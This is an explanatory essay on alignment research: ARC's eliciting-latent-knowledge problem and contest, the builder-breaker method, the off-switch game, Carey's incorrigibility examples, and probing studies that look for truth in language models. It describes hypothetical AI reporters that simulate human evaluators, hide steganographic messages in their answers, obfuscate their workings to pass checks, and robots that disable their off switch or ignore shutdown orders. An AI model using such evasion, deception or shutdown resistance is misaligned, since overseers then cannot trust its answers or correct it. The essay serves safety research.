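In Demski's probabilistic version of the game, the builder argues only that a bad outcome is unlikely. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, and a builder who thinks one is improbable has to state the assumptions that make it so. The breaker can attack an assumption by describing a plausible situation in which it is false. The players then ask whether this makes the assumption too improbable for the plan to rely on. The breaker can also look for a case that satisfies all the assumptions and still ends badly. The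 builder then has to argue in more detail or add an assumption.

Demski explains the difference with coins. Suppose the builder's argument assumes at least one of several coins will come up heads, and the breaker objects that they might all come up tails. With 10 fair coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is too small to matter. Under a strict reading of the worst-case standard, the breaker would win in both cases.

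An unlikely counterexample can still matter if there are many others like it. If a proposal has a hundred independent ways to fail, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10 per cent. The builder also has a reason to make few assumptions. If an argument needs five independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent.

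Demski suggests measuring a safety margin, the number of assumptions that could fail before no argument for safety is left. If there are three assumptions and three arguments, each using a different pair, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold. He warns that people could easily inflate the margin by lowering their standards for what counts as an argument.

Although he offers probabilities, he still wants the final argument to be rigorous and to specify exactly what it assumes and guarantees, because failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one try.

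### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks alignment researchers often confuse several reasons for worst-case thinking. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* he sorts these reasons by how to answer someone who calls a scenario far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| An opponent, such as a misaligned AI, is searching for a way to beat you | It would be a strange action to pick at random, but the search selects for actions like it |
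| Most of the possible outcomes are bad, though nobody is aiming for them | It's about as likely as I say, so let's argue about the distribution |
| You want a solution that is as general as possible | It may be surprisingly bad, but a solution to it will probably work in easier cases |
| You want to work where you can make the most difference | It's worse than I expect, but my work matters most there |
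| Many unlikely things could each ruin the plan | It probably won't happen, but it's worth preventing along with the others |

Shlegeris supports the argument about making a difference by supposing that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that depends on how much alignment progress people have made compared with how hard the problem is. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent, so a little progress helps about 25 times as much when the odds are even. People who think catastrophe is less likely than not should therefore concentrate on worlds that are worse than they expect, and people who think it is more likely than not should concentrate on better ones.

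Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had been confusing a misaligned AI with the training process that produces it. A misaligned AI will look for any gap in the safeguards, so blocking some of its options achieves little. Gradient descent isn't trying to harm anyone, so if it could produce a dangerous model, the risk depends on what share of the models it might find are dangerous. If half were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one.

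Both situations arise in the SmartVault. The planner searches for the plan with the best-looking forecast, so it may well find one that fakes the picture, however odd. But when the labels are correct, nothing in the data pushes gradient descent towards the human simulator. By Shlegeris's reasoning, the odds that training produces it should then matter, and a breaker who says only that it might hasn't shown how worried anyone should be.

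ARC's rule against relying on those odds makes more sense if the goal is a general solution. Shlegeris compares this to cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this usually isn't true, but a method that keeps messages secret under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. He would defend such an assumption only until someone convinced him that it made the problem impossible.

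## The record of play on eliciting latent knowledge

The builder lost the first round because every label came from someone who had seen only the video and the actions, and a human simulator can reproduce that person's labels from the same information. The builder's next three strategies try to get labels from people who know more than that viewer.

### Better labels

The simplest change is to have a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. To show the advantage, Christiano and colleagues suppose that a person who looked for weaknesses in the camera's software could think of a hundred. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and decides the camera is working. The operator's label records the tampering, so a reporter that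 simulates the viewer would contradict it. The direct translator would match the label unless the operator's trick had also fooled the predictor.

The breaker replies that the viewer could have thought of number 9. A reporter could simulate a more patient viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. Perfect reasoning of this kind would take far too much computation, so the breaker settles for a reporter that reasons in the human's Bayes net as well as it can. This reporter still makes mistakes, but the breaker supposes that it misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor does too. The direct translator is then also wrong, so it has no advantage in any training scene. The two reporters give different answers only later, when the AI running the vault uses something that no person's net contains, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions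 that look harmless to people.

So the builder tries to add the missing physics to the human's net. People extend their picture of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants could help them do it much faster. The assistants might themselves be misaligned, and the proposals for training them safely, such as iterated amplification, each have their own problems. Christiano and colleagues let the builder assume these problems are solved, because Christiano had spent some time on the obstacles to such methods and thought the most severe ones would still remain. With the assistants' help, the operator learns about the transistor effect, uses it to hack the camera, and labels the scene correctly.

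This time the breaker argues that people may run out of computation before they learn everything the predictor knows. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which keeps whatever improves its forecasts, while people and their assistants learn only by making changes that they understand. The same amount of computation may not produce the same knowledge in both cases. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The model that explains could easily take far more computation to train, but the builder is allowed only a little more than the unaligned benchmark uses. The bad reporter in this world reasons as well as it can in the best net that people managed to reach. As far as they and their assistants can tell, it answers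 every training question correctly.

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than people do, they could let it do the learning and adopt the result, as imitative generalization proposes. The builder hopes that the search will improve the human's account of transistors and keep familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber". The breaker gives a reply much like Christiano's failure story for the method: the net that best predicts the footage may not use those variables, and people could then label only the footage.

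### A predictor with no concept of a diamond

In this literature, an ontology is the set of basic things from which a model builds its picture of the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's basic things don't match ours. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the part of ELK in which the predictor does inference in an unfamiliar net and the difficulty is finding out how that net corresponds to the human's.

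"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" often illustrates the mismatch with physics. People might think in terms of solid objects while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. The report presents these pictures as useful but not as predictions. The mismatch could also run the other way, with an AI that forecasts decades of events from principles about how ideas spread through societies and never refers to what any individual believes. The report's main concern is a mess that fits neither description. In 2021, some of the computation inside large language models was recognisable, but quite a lot of it was not, and the report considers it possible that models will become harder to understand as they pass human ability.

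Christiano and colleagues think the builder still has a chance even though people lack the resources to learn on their own what the predictor knows, because understanding a net that already exists may be much easier than discovering it. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the code, a computer big enough to run it, and the program that turns the result into video. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code and video of ourselves walking around and talking, within a few years we might find which parts of the code correspond to us, and the right answer might then be obvious.

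However, Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any net, and "it might be obvious" doesn't supply one. Searching for a reporter that matches people's labels could still produce a human simulator. After three rounds, the builder has better labels but still faces the original difficulty. Christiano and colleagues guess that this difficulty makes up anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of what remains of ELK, and that much of the rest lies in cases where the predictor itself runs some kind of learning or planning.

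### Penalties on the reporter

The builder's other option is to look inside the reporter. Training can add a regularizer, a penalty that depends on how a reporter computes its answers:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty. When every label is correct, the two reporters tie on the answers, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the direct translator starts 0.001 behind. With λ at 0.1, as in Christiano and colleagues' sample code, its penalty must then be lower by more than 0.01 for it to win.

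A complexity penalty can fail to favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of a person and the translator needs only a dictionary, but the dictionary can be longer than the model, as in the Game of Life example. The dictionary grows with each layer that separates the predictor's physics from ours. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question doesn't help, because the breaker can make even a single dictionary entry arbitrarily long.

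A penalty on computation time gives the builder a better chance. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reason through the human's net, while the direct translator might only have to look something up. The breaker first replies by making the predictor enormous. If its net has 10¹³ variables and a question depends on one in every thousand of them, the translator has to read ten billion, while the computation needed to simulate a person might stay fixed. The builder answers that the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and the translator can reuse that inference. The human simulator has to do its own, which can be extremely hard. Deciphering an encrypted message on the screen, for example, would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

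The breaker then points out that the training questions may never require inference that hard. An encrypted message would probably defeat the direct translator as well, so it wouldn't separate the two reporters. To win, the builder would need a set of training questions that take the simulator a lot of computation and the translator little, with no other shortcut that saves the simulator even more time. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone would find such a set, and they thought this counterexample left more hope than the earlier ones.

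Another penalty discourages the reporter from relying on "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late from other variables. The human simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last. The direct translator can stop as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. Suppose a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and much later the picture rips. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator can't answer until it knows whether the rip will appear on video. To apply the penalty, training can give the reporter only the predictor's inputs and the random numbers it used, and penalize the reporter for the computation it needs to work out anything else.

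A penalty like this on computation rewards a reporter for stopping early. The ideal reporter would stop when it had found a conclusive argument about where the diamond is. A worse reporter would also stop when it had found a conclusive argument about what people will believe. People's beliefs are correct in every training scene, so this extra rule never leads to a wrong answer there, and it sometimes saves computation. But a very competent thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, it is already certain that people won't believe there was a theft, but not whether there will be one. The worse reporter stops there and answers that the diamond is safe.

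#### A check on correlations

People could also compare a reporter's answers across many scenes, which might reveal mistakes that no single scene does. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. In general there is a 1 per cent chance that it does, and a 1 per cent chance that the vault tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of the vault's plans have a harmless-looking feature, X, such as reading one memory location over and over, which can corrupt the neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. The predictor models this and puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent when X is present. People can see X but don't know what it does, so their estimate stays at 1 per cent.

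When X is present, the predictor's forecasts show a safe diamond about half the time. The human simulator explains each of these forecasts as a person would, reasoning that either the vault stopped the robber or something tampered with the camera, that the two are equally likely, and that both happening would be a strange coincidence. It therefore reports tampering in about 25 per cent of scenes, a saved diamond in about 25 per cent, and both in almost none, whereas independent events would coincide in about 6 per cent. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of scenes, a saved diamond in 1 per cent, and both in about half of one per cent, as independence predicts. Penalising the simulator's departure from independence would favour the translator.

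The breaker's reporter starts from the human simulator's answers and adjusts them until they no longer show patterns that people would find suspicious. To know which way to adjust them, it has to find out whether people's estimates are too high or too low. Running a huge predictor many times to check would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human's net might be good enough to expose the errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's net, the reporter can run the small model many times and still use much less computation than the translator. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give honest translation a large advantage.

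At first, they thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favors the direct translator. By the end of these rounds, they thought several of their techniques handled the simplest version of that problem, and they weren't sure whether any fundamental difficulty remained or only a series of technical ones.

### The contest

ARC held its contest for outsiders in early 2022. The rules, set out in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, didn't ask anyone to solve the problem. An entry could win if the breaker would need to add something new to the test case in order to defeat it. ARC listed the features that it had already used:

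- The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, and the dictionary between them can be as complicated as the breaker likes.
- Each of the human's variables depends on a fixed share of the predictor, which can be as large as the breaker likes, so translating takes a great deal of computation.
- People can't think of questions that would force the human simulator to do hard inference.
- A model can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true.
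- The predictor is enormous but has a short description, in the way that a few physical laws can govern a vast simulation.
- Some tampering leaves no trace that people could ever find, and has nothing recognisable in common with the tampering that they do find.

A new proposal had to work in a world with all of these features at once, or its author had to argue that some were impossible or couldn't occur together. ARC also warned entrants about the breaker's favourite strategy, which was to suppose that a model trained on some loss outputs whatever minimizes that loss. The entrant then had to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model or why the model would be harmless.

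The Alignment Research Center (ARC) promised $5,000 for any proposal that cleared the bar, and up to $50,000 for one that it hadn't thought of and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It first judged the entries that arrived before 14 January. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

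The contest had received 197 proposals when it closed in February. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and honourable mentions of $1,000 each for 24 other proposals. No proposal won the $50,000 prize. ARC grouped roughly 90 per cent of the submissions by the counterexamples that defeated them.

### Making the answers carry information

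Only the direct translator gives different answers for the two worlds that look the same on camera, so one family of proposals would reward reporters in training for answers that vary more. That variation could be measured, for example, by how hard the answers are to predict or how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The breaker's reporter works out what a person would think possible given the video, then picks one of those possibilities at random, using the predictor's internal state as the seed. In the toy vault from earlier, the camera shows a diamond on 95 days in 100, and on 5 of those 95 days the diamond is gone. The random reporter would also answer "gone" on about 5 of the 95 days, so its answers would vary as much as the direct translator's, but on average it would catch only one theft in 19. Training wouldn't expose it, because people are sure what happened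 in the labelled scenes, which leaves the reporter only one possibility to pick.

Choosing at random adds very little work, so if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, simulating a person and choosing at random is too. ARC had already listed that gap. The best proposals of this kind received honourable mentions.

The weakness of random answers is that nobody can use them. The most popular family of proposals tried to exploit this by rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. In most versions, the second AI had to guess the predictor's internal state. In others, it had to forecast later footage, or attack or defend the vault's sensors. Honest answers about what is happening ought to help with any of these tasks, and a limited second AI wouldn't be able to decode random ones. This family accounts for 16 of the 29 entries in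 ARC's list of prizewinning families.

A reporter can be useful without being honest by hiding messages in its answers, which is called steganography. The choice of wording can carry a code, and so can the answers to questions on which people have no firm opinion. Twenty such yes-or-no questions allow 2²⁰ messages, about a million. ARC thinks these channels are practically always available. It didn't count them as a new assumption, so proposals that failed this way could get only an honourable mention.

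Better versions removed the channels by stripping out the wording, allowing only a few possible answers, or requiring all the answers to fit together so that a reporter couldn't make them up one at a time. The breaker then had to suppose that the reporter could hide its message in the choice of an entire consistent world. This is possible because some facts are so loosely connected to everything else that any value will fit. ARC's simplest example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which an entrant could deal with by not asking about it. But whether someone has tampered with the camera can also be a loose fact, and the owner has to ask about that. If people think tampering is possible and the video can't settle it, the reporter can give whichever answer helps the second AI most. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this with a reasonable amount of computation. It regarded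 the assumption that one could as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so it gave prizes to proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

### Small changes and resemblance to people

Sam Marks is the only name that ARC lists under continuity, the idea that a small change in the world should lead to a small change in the answers. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and that it is safe in the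 tenth.

Training could search for pairs of scenes in which the predictor's internal states are very close and penalize a reporter whose answers about them differ widely. This works only if close states represent similar worlds. The breaker supposes that the predictor stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to one sentence barely changes the list but may change what it describes from a safe diamond to a stolen one. With such a predictor, the direct translator's answers change sharply between close states, and the human simulator's answers may change less.

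The builder could ask the predictor to learn a smoother representation, but it is unclear whether one always exists. The world isn't always smooth either. In one of ARC's examples, a slight change in a ball's momentum causes an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later. ARC thought that some definition of continuity might avoid these problems, but it had neither seen nor found one.

Other entrants noticed that a human simulator has to contain a model of a person, and proposed searching for that model. One could train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal state, or measure how much one has to change the reporter before it predicts people well. Training would penalise reporters that made this prediction easy. Because every good reporter matches the training answers, the test would have to use other behaviour, such as what people say when they are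 unsure.

In the breaker's world, training produces a human simulator with scrambled workings. It gives the same answers as an unscrambled one, but nobody can easily adapt any part of it to another task. Cryptographers study an extreme form of this scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, and many of them think it possible. ARC thinks that a much weaker form would defeat each of the proposals it received. Unscrambling the reporter could be harder than training a new model of people from scratch, so the test would detect no more of such a model in it than in the direct translator. And if human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, the simulator could still be simpler and faster after the scrambling is added.

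The same reply defeated an attempt to repair one of the regularizers in the original report. Christiano and colleagues had noted that a human simulator works with almost any predictor, since it needs only the forecast video, while a direct translator works with only one. They considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker's reporter avoids this penalty by first checking that it has the predictor it expects, and giving nonsense answers if it doesn't. Storing that check takes little space if the predictor has a short description. Two contest entries therefore proposed to penalize a reporter that people could easily *change* into one that works with many predictors. The breaker can scramble the reporter's workings so that nobody can easily change it.

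### The other prizewinners

Most of the remaining prizes went to proposals that restrict the reporter's access to the predictor. The direct translator and the human simulator need different parts of the predictor, so one could penalize the reporter for every part it uses, fix a few parts in advance for each question, or show it a random selection. The competent thief is again a counterexample to penalizing each part, because it can take fewer parts to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true. Fixing the parts in advance fails if the predictor keeps a running list of facts and nobody can say where on the list the diamond will be. A random selection fails if the simulator needs far fewer parts than the translator, since almost any selection that is enough for the translator is then also enough for the simulator.

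Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known only as P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would be enough to answer questions but not enough to predict what the camera will show. However, the best way to compress the state may be to run a human simulator first and store only its conclusions. That would discard everything that means nothing to people, including whatever an honest reporter would need. ARC wasn't sure that anyone could compute such a compression, but thought the proposal made a bad reporter's job harder.

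Abram Demski, who also proposed the probabilistic version of the game, won a prize for a proposal that uses "what if" questions, which ask what else would be true if the answer to one question had been different. Training finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, then reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation. People judge whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that checks one small part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates people. If it has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the "what if" and simulates a person who is thinking about it. Altering this one part is a much smaller change than rearranging a whole imagined world, so training would always find that change, and the answers would all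 make sense to people.

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel proposed variants of an approach that trains a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and a reporter for each. For a simple enough predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter. After that, the reporter should need only a small update at each step, which would be less work than switching to a human simulator. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers are similarly optimistic because they expect a system trained to be honest early on to stay honest.

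The breaker supposes that the predictor later acquires a second, very different way of forecasting. The predictor might average the new forecasts with the old ones and give the new ones very little weight at first, so that its behaviour changes smoothly. But the direct translator must be able to translate the new method in full as soon as it appears. It could be easier to add a human simulator for the new method alone. The reporter's honesty would then depend on which method the predictor used.

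In another proposal, the predictor could hand some of its work to a second AI that reasons in human terms, which would give the predictor a reason to describe the situation accurately. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter describes an imaginary room where a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and the computer's output will decide what happens next. The second AI spends its effort on the calculation, and its picture of the world has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

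### How much the failures have in common

| Proposal | What it repairs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The vault's operator supplies the labels | Viewers miss the operator's tricks | The reporter reasons in the human's net as well as it can |
| AI assistants help people do science | The human's net lacks the relevant facts | Gradient descent may learn more for the same computation |
| People adopt the best-predicting net | Science costs too much | The net may contain no "diamond" |
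| Penalty on computation time | Labels can't separate the two reporters | Translating from a huge predictor may take longer than simulating a person |
| Penalty on downstream variables | The translator's cost grows with the predictor | What people will believe may be settled before the truth is |
| Penalty on inconsistency | The simulator treats each scene separately | The reporter adjusts its answers to pass the checks |
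| Reward for variable answers | The simulator can't tell apart worlds that look alike | The predictor's state serves as a random seed |
| Reward for helping a second AI | Random answers are useless | The reporter hides messages in its free choices |
| Penalty on sudden changes of answer | The simulator's answer flips once the tampering becomes invisible | The predictor's state may be a list of sentences |
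| Penalty on resembling a model of people | The simulator contains a model of a person | The simulator's workings are scrambled |
| "What if" changes to the predictor | The simulator doesn't use the predictor's own variables | The reporter reads the change as a coded message |
| A series of gradually stronger predictors | Honest translation starts out simple | The predictor may acquire a new way of forecasting |

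The counterexamples in the right-hand column share an assumption, which is that honest translation is far harder than simulating a person. Rolling dice, scrambling and passing consistency checks are all small additions to a human simulator, so under that assumption the simulator is still easier than honest translation. ARC relies on the same assumption against several minor families of proposals, including one that hides random parts of the input from the reporter and one that trains it on the judgements of more and more careful people. These defeats therefore aren't independent evidence against the proposals. If honest translation turned out to be easy in real networks, many of the proposals would be worth trying again. The builder can't appeal to that possibility under the worst-case standard, and nothing in the record of play shows how likely it is.

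Before the contest, ARC had described a large space of possible strategies, of which it had explored a small fraction. Afterwards, it reported that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. Some convergence was to be expected, because the entrants had all read the same report, with the same examples and the same list of counterexamples to beat. It could also mean that there are only a few good approaches to the problem. ARC did find some new perspectives, tricks and counterexamples in the submissions.

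Some of ARC's fuzzy judgement calls were about whether a proposal needed a new counterexample. ARC found proposals that penalize the reporter for each part of the predictor particularly awkward. The counterexample that breaks them has exactly the same structure as the competent thief, but its details differ, and ARC couldn't say whether that made it new. It didn't have to decide, because most of these entries also contained something else that took a more complicated counterexample to break.

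## Turning a counterexample into a proof or an experiment

ARC's judges had to argue over whether a counterexample was new because every counterexample in the contest was a story. If the builder states a proposal in mathematics, the breaker can answer in mathematics, and nobody has to judge whether the conclusion follows. If the builder writes the proposal as code, the breaker can run it on a trained network and look for a failure.

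### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal if it is turned off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposed removing this reason by building machines that try to do what a person wants but are unsure what that is.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person allows the action only when it does some good, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. The robot averages over the values of U that it thinks possible (E stands for the average):

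E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, so its average can't be smaller than the average of U or smaller than 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the robot's action has value U, which is +10 or −10 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because half the time the person allows an action worth 10 and the other half stops a harmful one. The gain comes entirely from what the person's choice reveals about U, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed to random events such as lightning.

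People make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. A cruder version, with a person who is wrong one time in ten whatever the stakes, is easier to work out by hand:

| What the robot believes about U | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
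| +10 or −10 at even odds | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| +10 with 95 per cent probability, otherwise −10 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Certainly +10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, the robot should wait only if the probability that the person judges correctly is higher than the probability it gives to the action being good. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and expects to lose by waiting for anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as a corollary. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler can reach the switch. But the table shows only the payoffs the robot expects. If it is certain that U is +10 and U is really −10, it will disable the switch and the person will lose 10.

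The builders had found a weak point in their own proposal. They warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct and an underconfident one would be ineffective, and left the effects of a wrong model for later work.

### A sign error

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct, given what it has seen. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenged that assumption. His robot is unsure what the person wants, as the proposal requires, but a programmer may have made a mistake in listing what the person might want.

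In his game, a number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10 per cent of cases, the machine's code has a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

The person can order the faulty machine to shut down, and the machine will treat the order as evidence about θ. But nothing it could learn about θ would make the risky action look worse than shutting down, which is worth 0, so it carries on. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and each of these is worth −50. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, and the person would do better not to switch the machine on.

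Carey then tried repairs. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the person can tell it to take the safe action, then tell it to shut down if it reaches the start of the risky path. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the faulty machine can find a route around the point where the person can stop it. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because the working machine would then shut down too and do nothing useful. It is better to give it exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on. This works if the detour lowers the machine's reward even slightly, but if the detour adds even a trivial bonus, the machine takes it and the average is negative again.

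Every round of this builder–breaker game can be checked by arithmetic. Carey found no mistake in the proof, but he objected that programmers can't reasonably be expected to satisfy its premise. The machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. He wanted shutdown to depend on one small module that people could verify, so that it would work even if the rest of the code were wrong. He thought it was quite feasible to describe such a system in the same mathematical framework.

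*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends earlier theorems on shutdown resistance to a wide class of machines that maximise expected reward. Like those theorems, its proposition relies on assumptions about the machine's options, including that the machine can replace its future rewards with a high constant.

### The human simulator as a theorem

ARC's main counterexample has also become a theorem, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses causal diagrams, which are like Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and reward. It defines an honest answer as the value that the agent itself considers most probable. An evaluator rewards the agent whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. An agent that always gives that guess is an "evaluation simulator", and the human simulator is the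 case in which the evaluator is a person.

They prove two results about this agent:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and those mistakes follow a pattern that can be learned, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between such agents *may* produce an evaluation simulator.

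In the SmartVault story, the mislabelled theft scene is a small case of the first result, and the undetectable theft is a case of the second. The proof shows that the second result, and so the undetectable theft, depends on training having no preference among agents that score equally well. A regularizer is an attempt to give training such a preference. The "impossibility" in the title therefore covers only guarantees based on the agent's behaviour, and leaves open methods that look at how the agent computes its answers.

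The theorem also leaves out one case from the story, the predictor with no concept of a diamond, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the evaluator think in terms of the same variables. They point out that in that case it may be hard even to say what an honest answer would be. The second result gives no probability for what may happen, so only experiments can show which agent real training tends to produce.

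### Looking for truth without labels

The labels caused the trouble in both results, because a person or some other fallible judge produced them. Burns, Ye and colleagues, a group mostly at Berkeley, tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They searched for truth in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other features inside a language model to obey such a rule.

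For every yes–no question, they wrote one text that answers yes ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and one that answers no, and recorded the model's activations for each. They subtracted the average of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts, so that the method wouldn't simply pick up the last word. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a number between 0 and 1. This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "no" text, the loss for one question is:

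loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. That alone would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it for being unsure. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is right. A consistent probe that marked every truth as false would have the same loss, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the better score.

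Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 per cent. The more interesting test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

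This suggests that the model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one. However, Burns and colleagues noticed that a prefix of *correct* answers had much the same effect, so the model may only have been reacting to an unusual prompt. They also couldn't test the method on models that actively lied, because they had none. They described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own work as an empirical one that current models could help with. A method that usually finds the truth would be useful to them, but by ARC's standard it would still be open to a counterexample.

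### Banana, Shed and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) presented the counterexample a year later, as a proof and a set of experiments. Rohin Shah, a co-author, had earlier asked Christiano when a failure story was strong enough to act on.

They first proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes–no property of a question, such as whether its text contains the word "banana". Let the probe output 1 for the "yes" text and 0 for the "no" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss vanish and no probe can do better. They also proved that anyone can convert a given probe, including one that tracks the truth, into a probe with any other pattern of answers and the same loss. (This second proof uses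 a slightly corrected version of the formula.)

Farquhar and colleagues noted that although these probes exist, training might not find them, and a probe as simple as a weighted sum might not be able to express them. A builder could dismiss such probes as ARC dismissed the reporter that starts saying "banana" in 2022. Perhaps truth is the most prominent consistent feature in a language model, so training finds it.

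Farquhar and colleagues ran the method mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using 50 random starting points for each probe. In the first experiment, the model read film reviews, and the probe was meant to classify each review as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and many of the probes distinguished Banana from Shed perfectly.

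They acknowledged that nobody's data contains anything so crude, and in the next experiment they used a distraction that could plausibly occur. The prompt now mentioned Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but were poor at predicting whether the review was positive.

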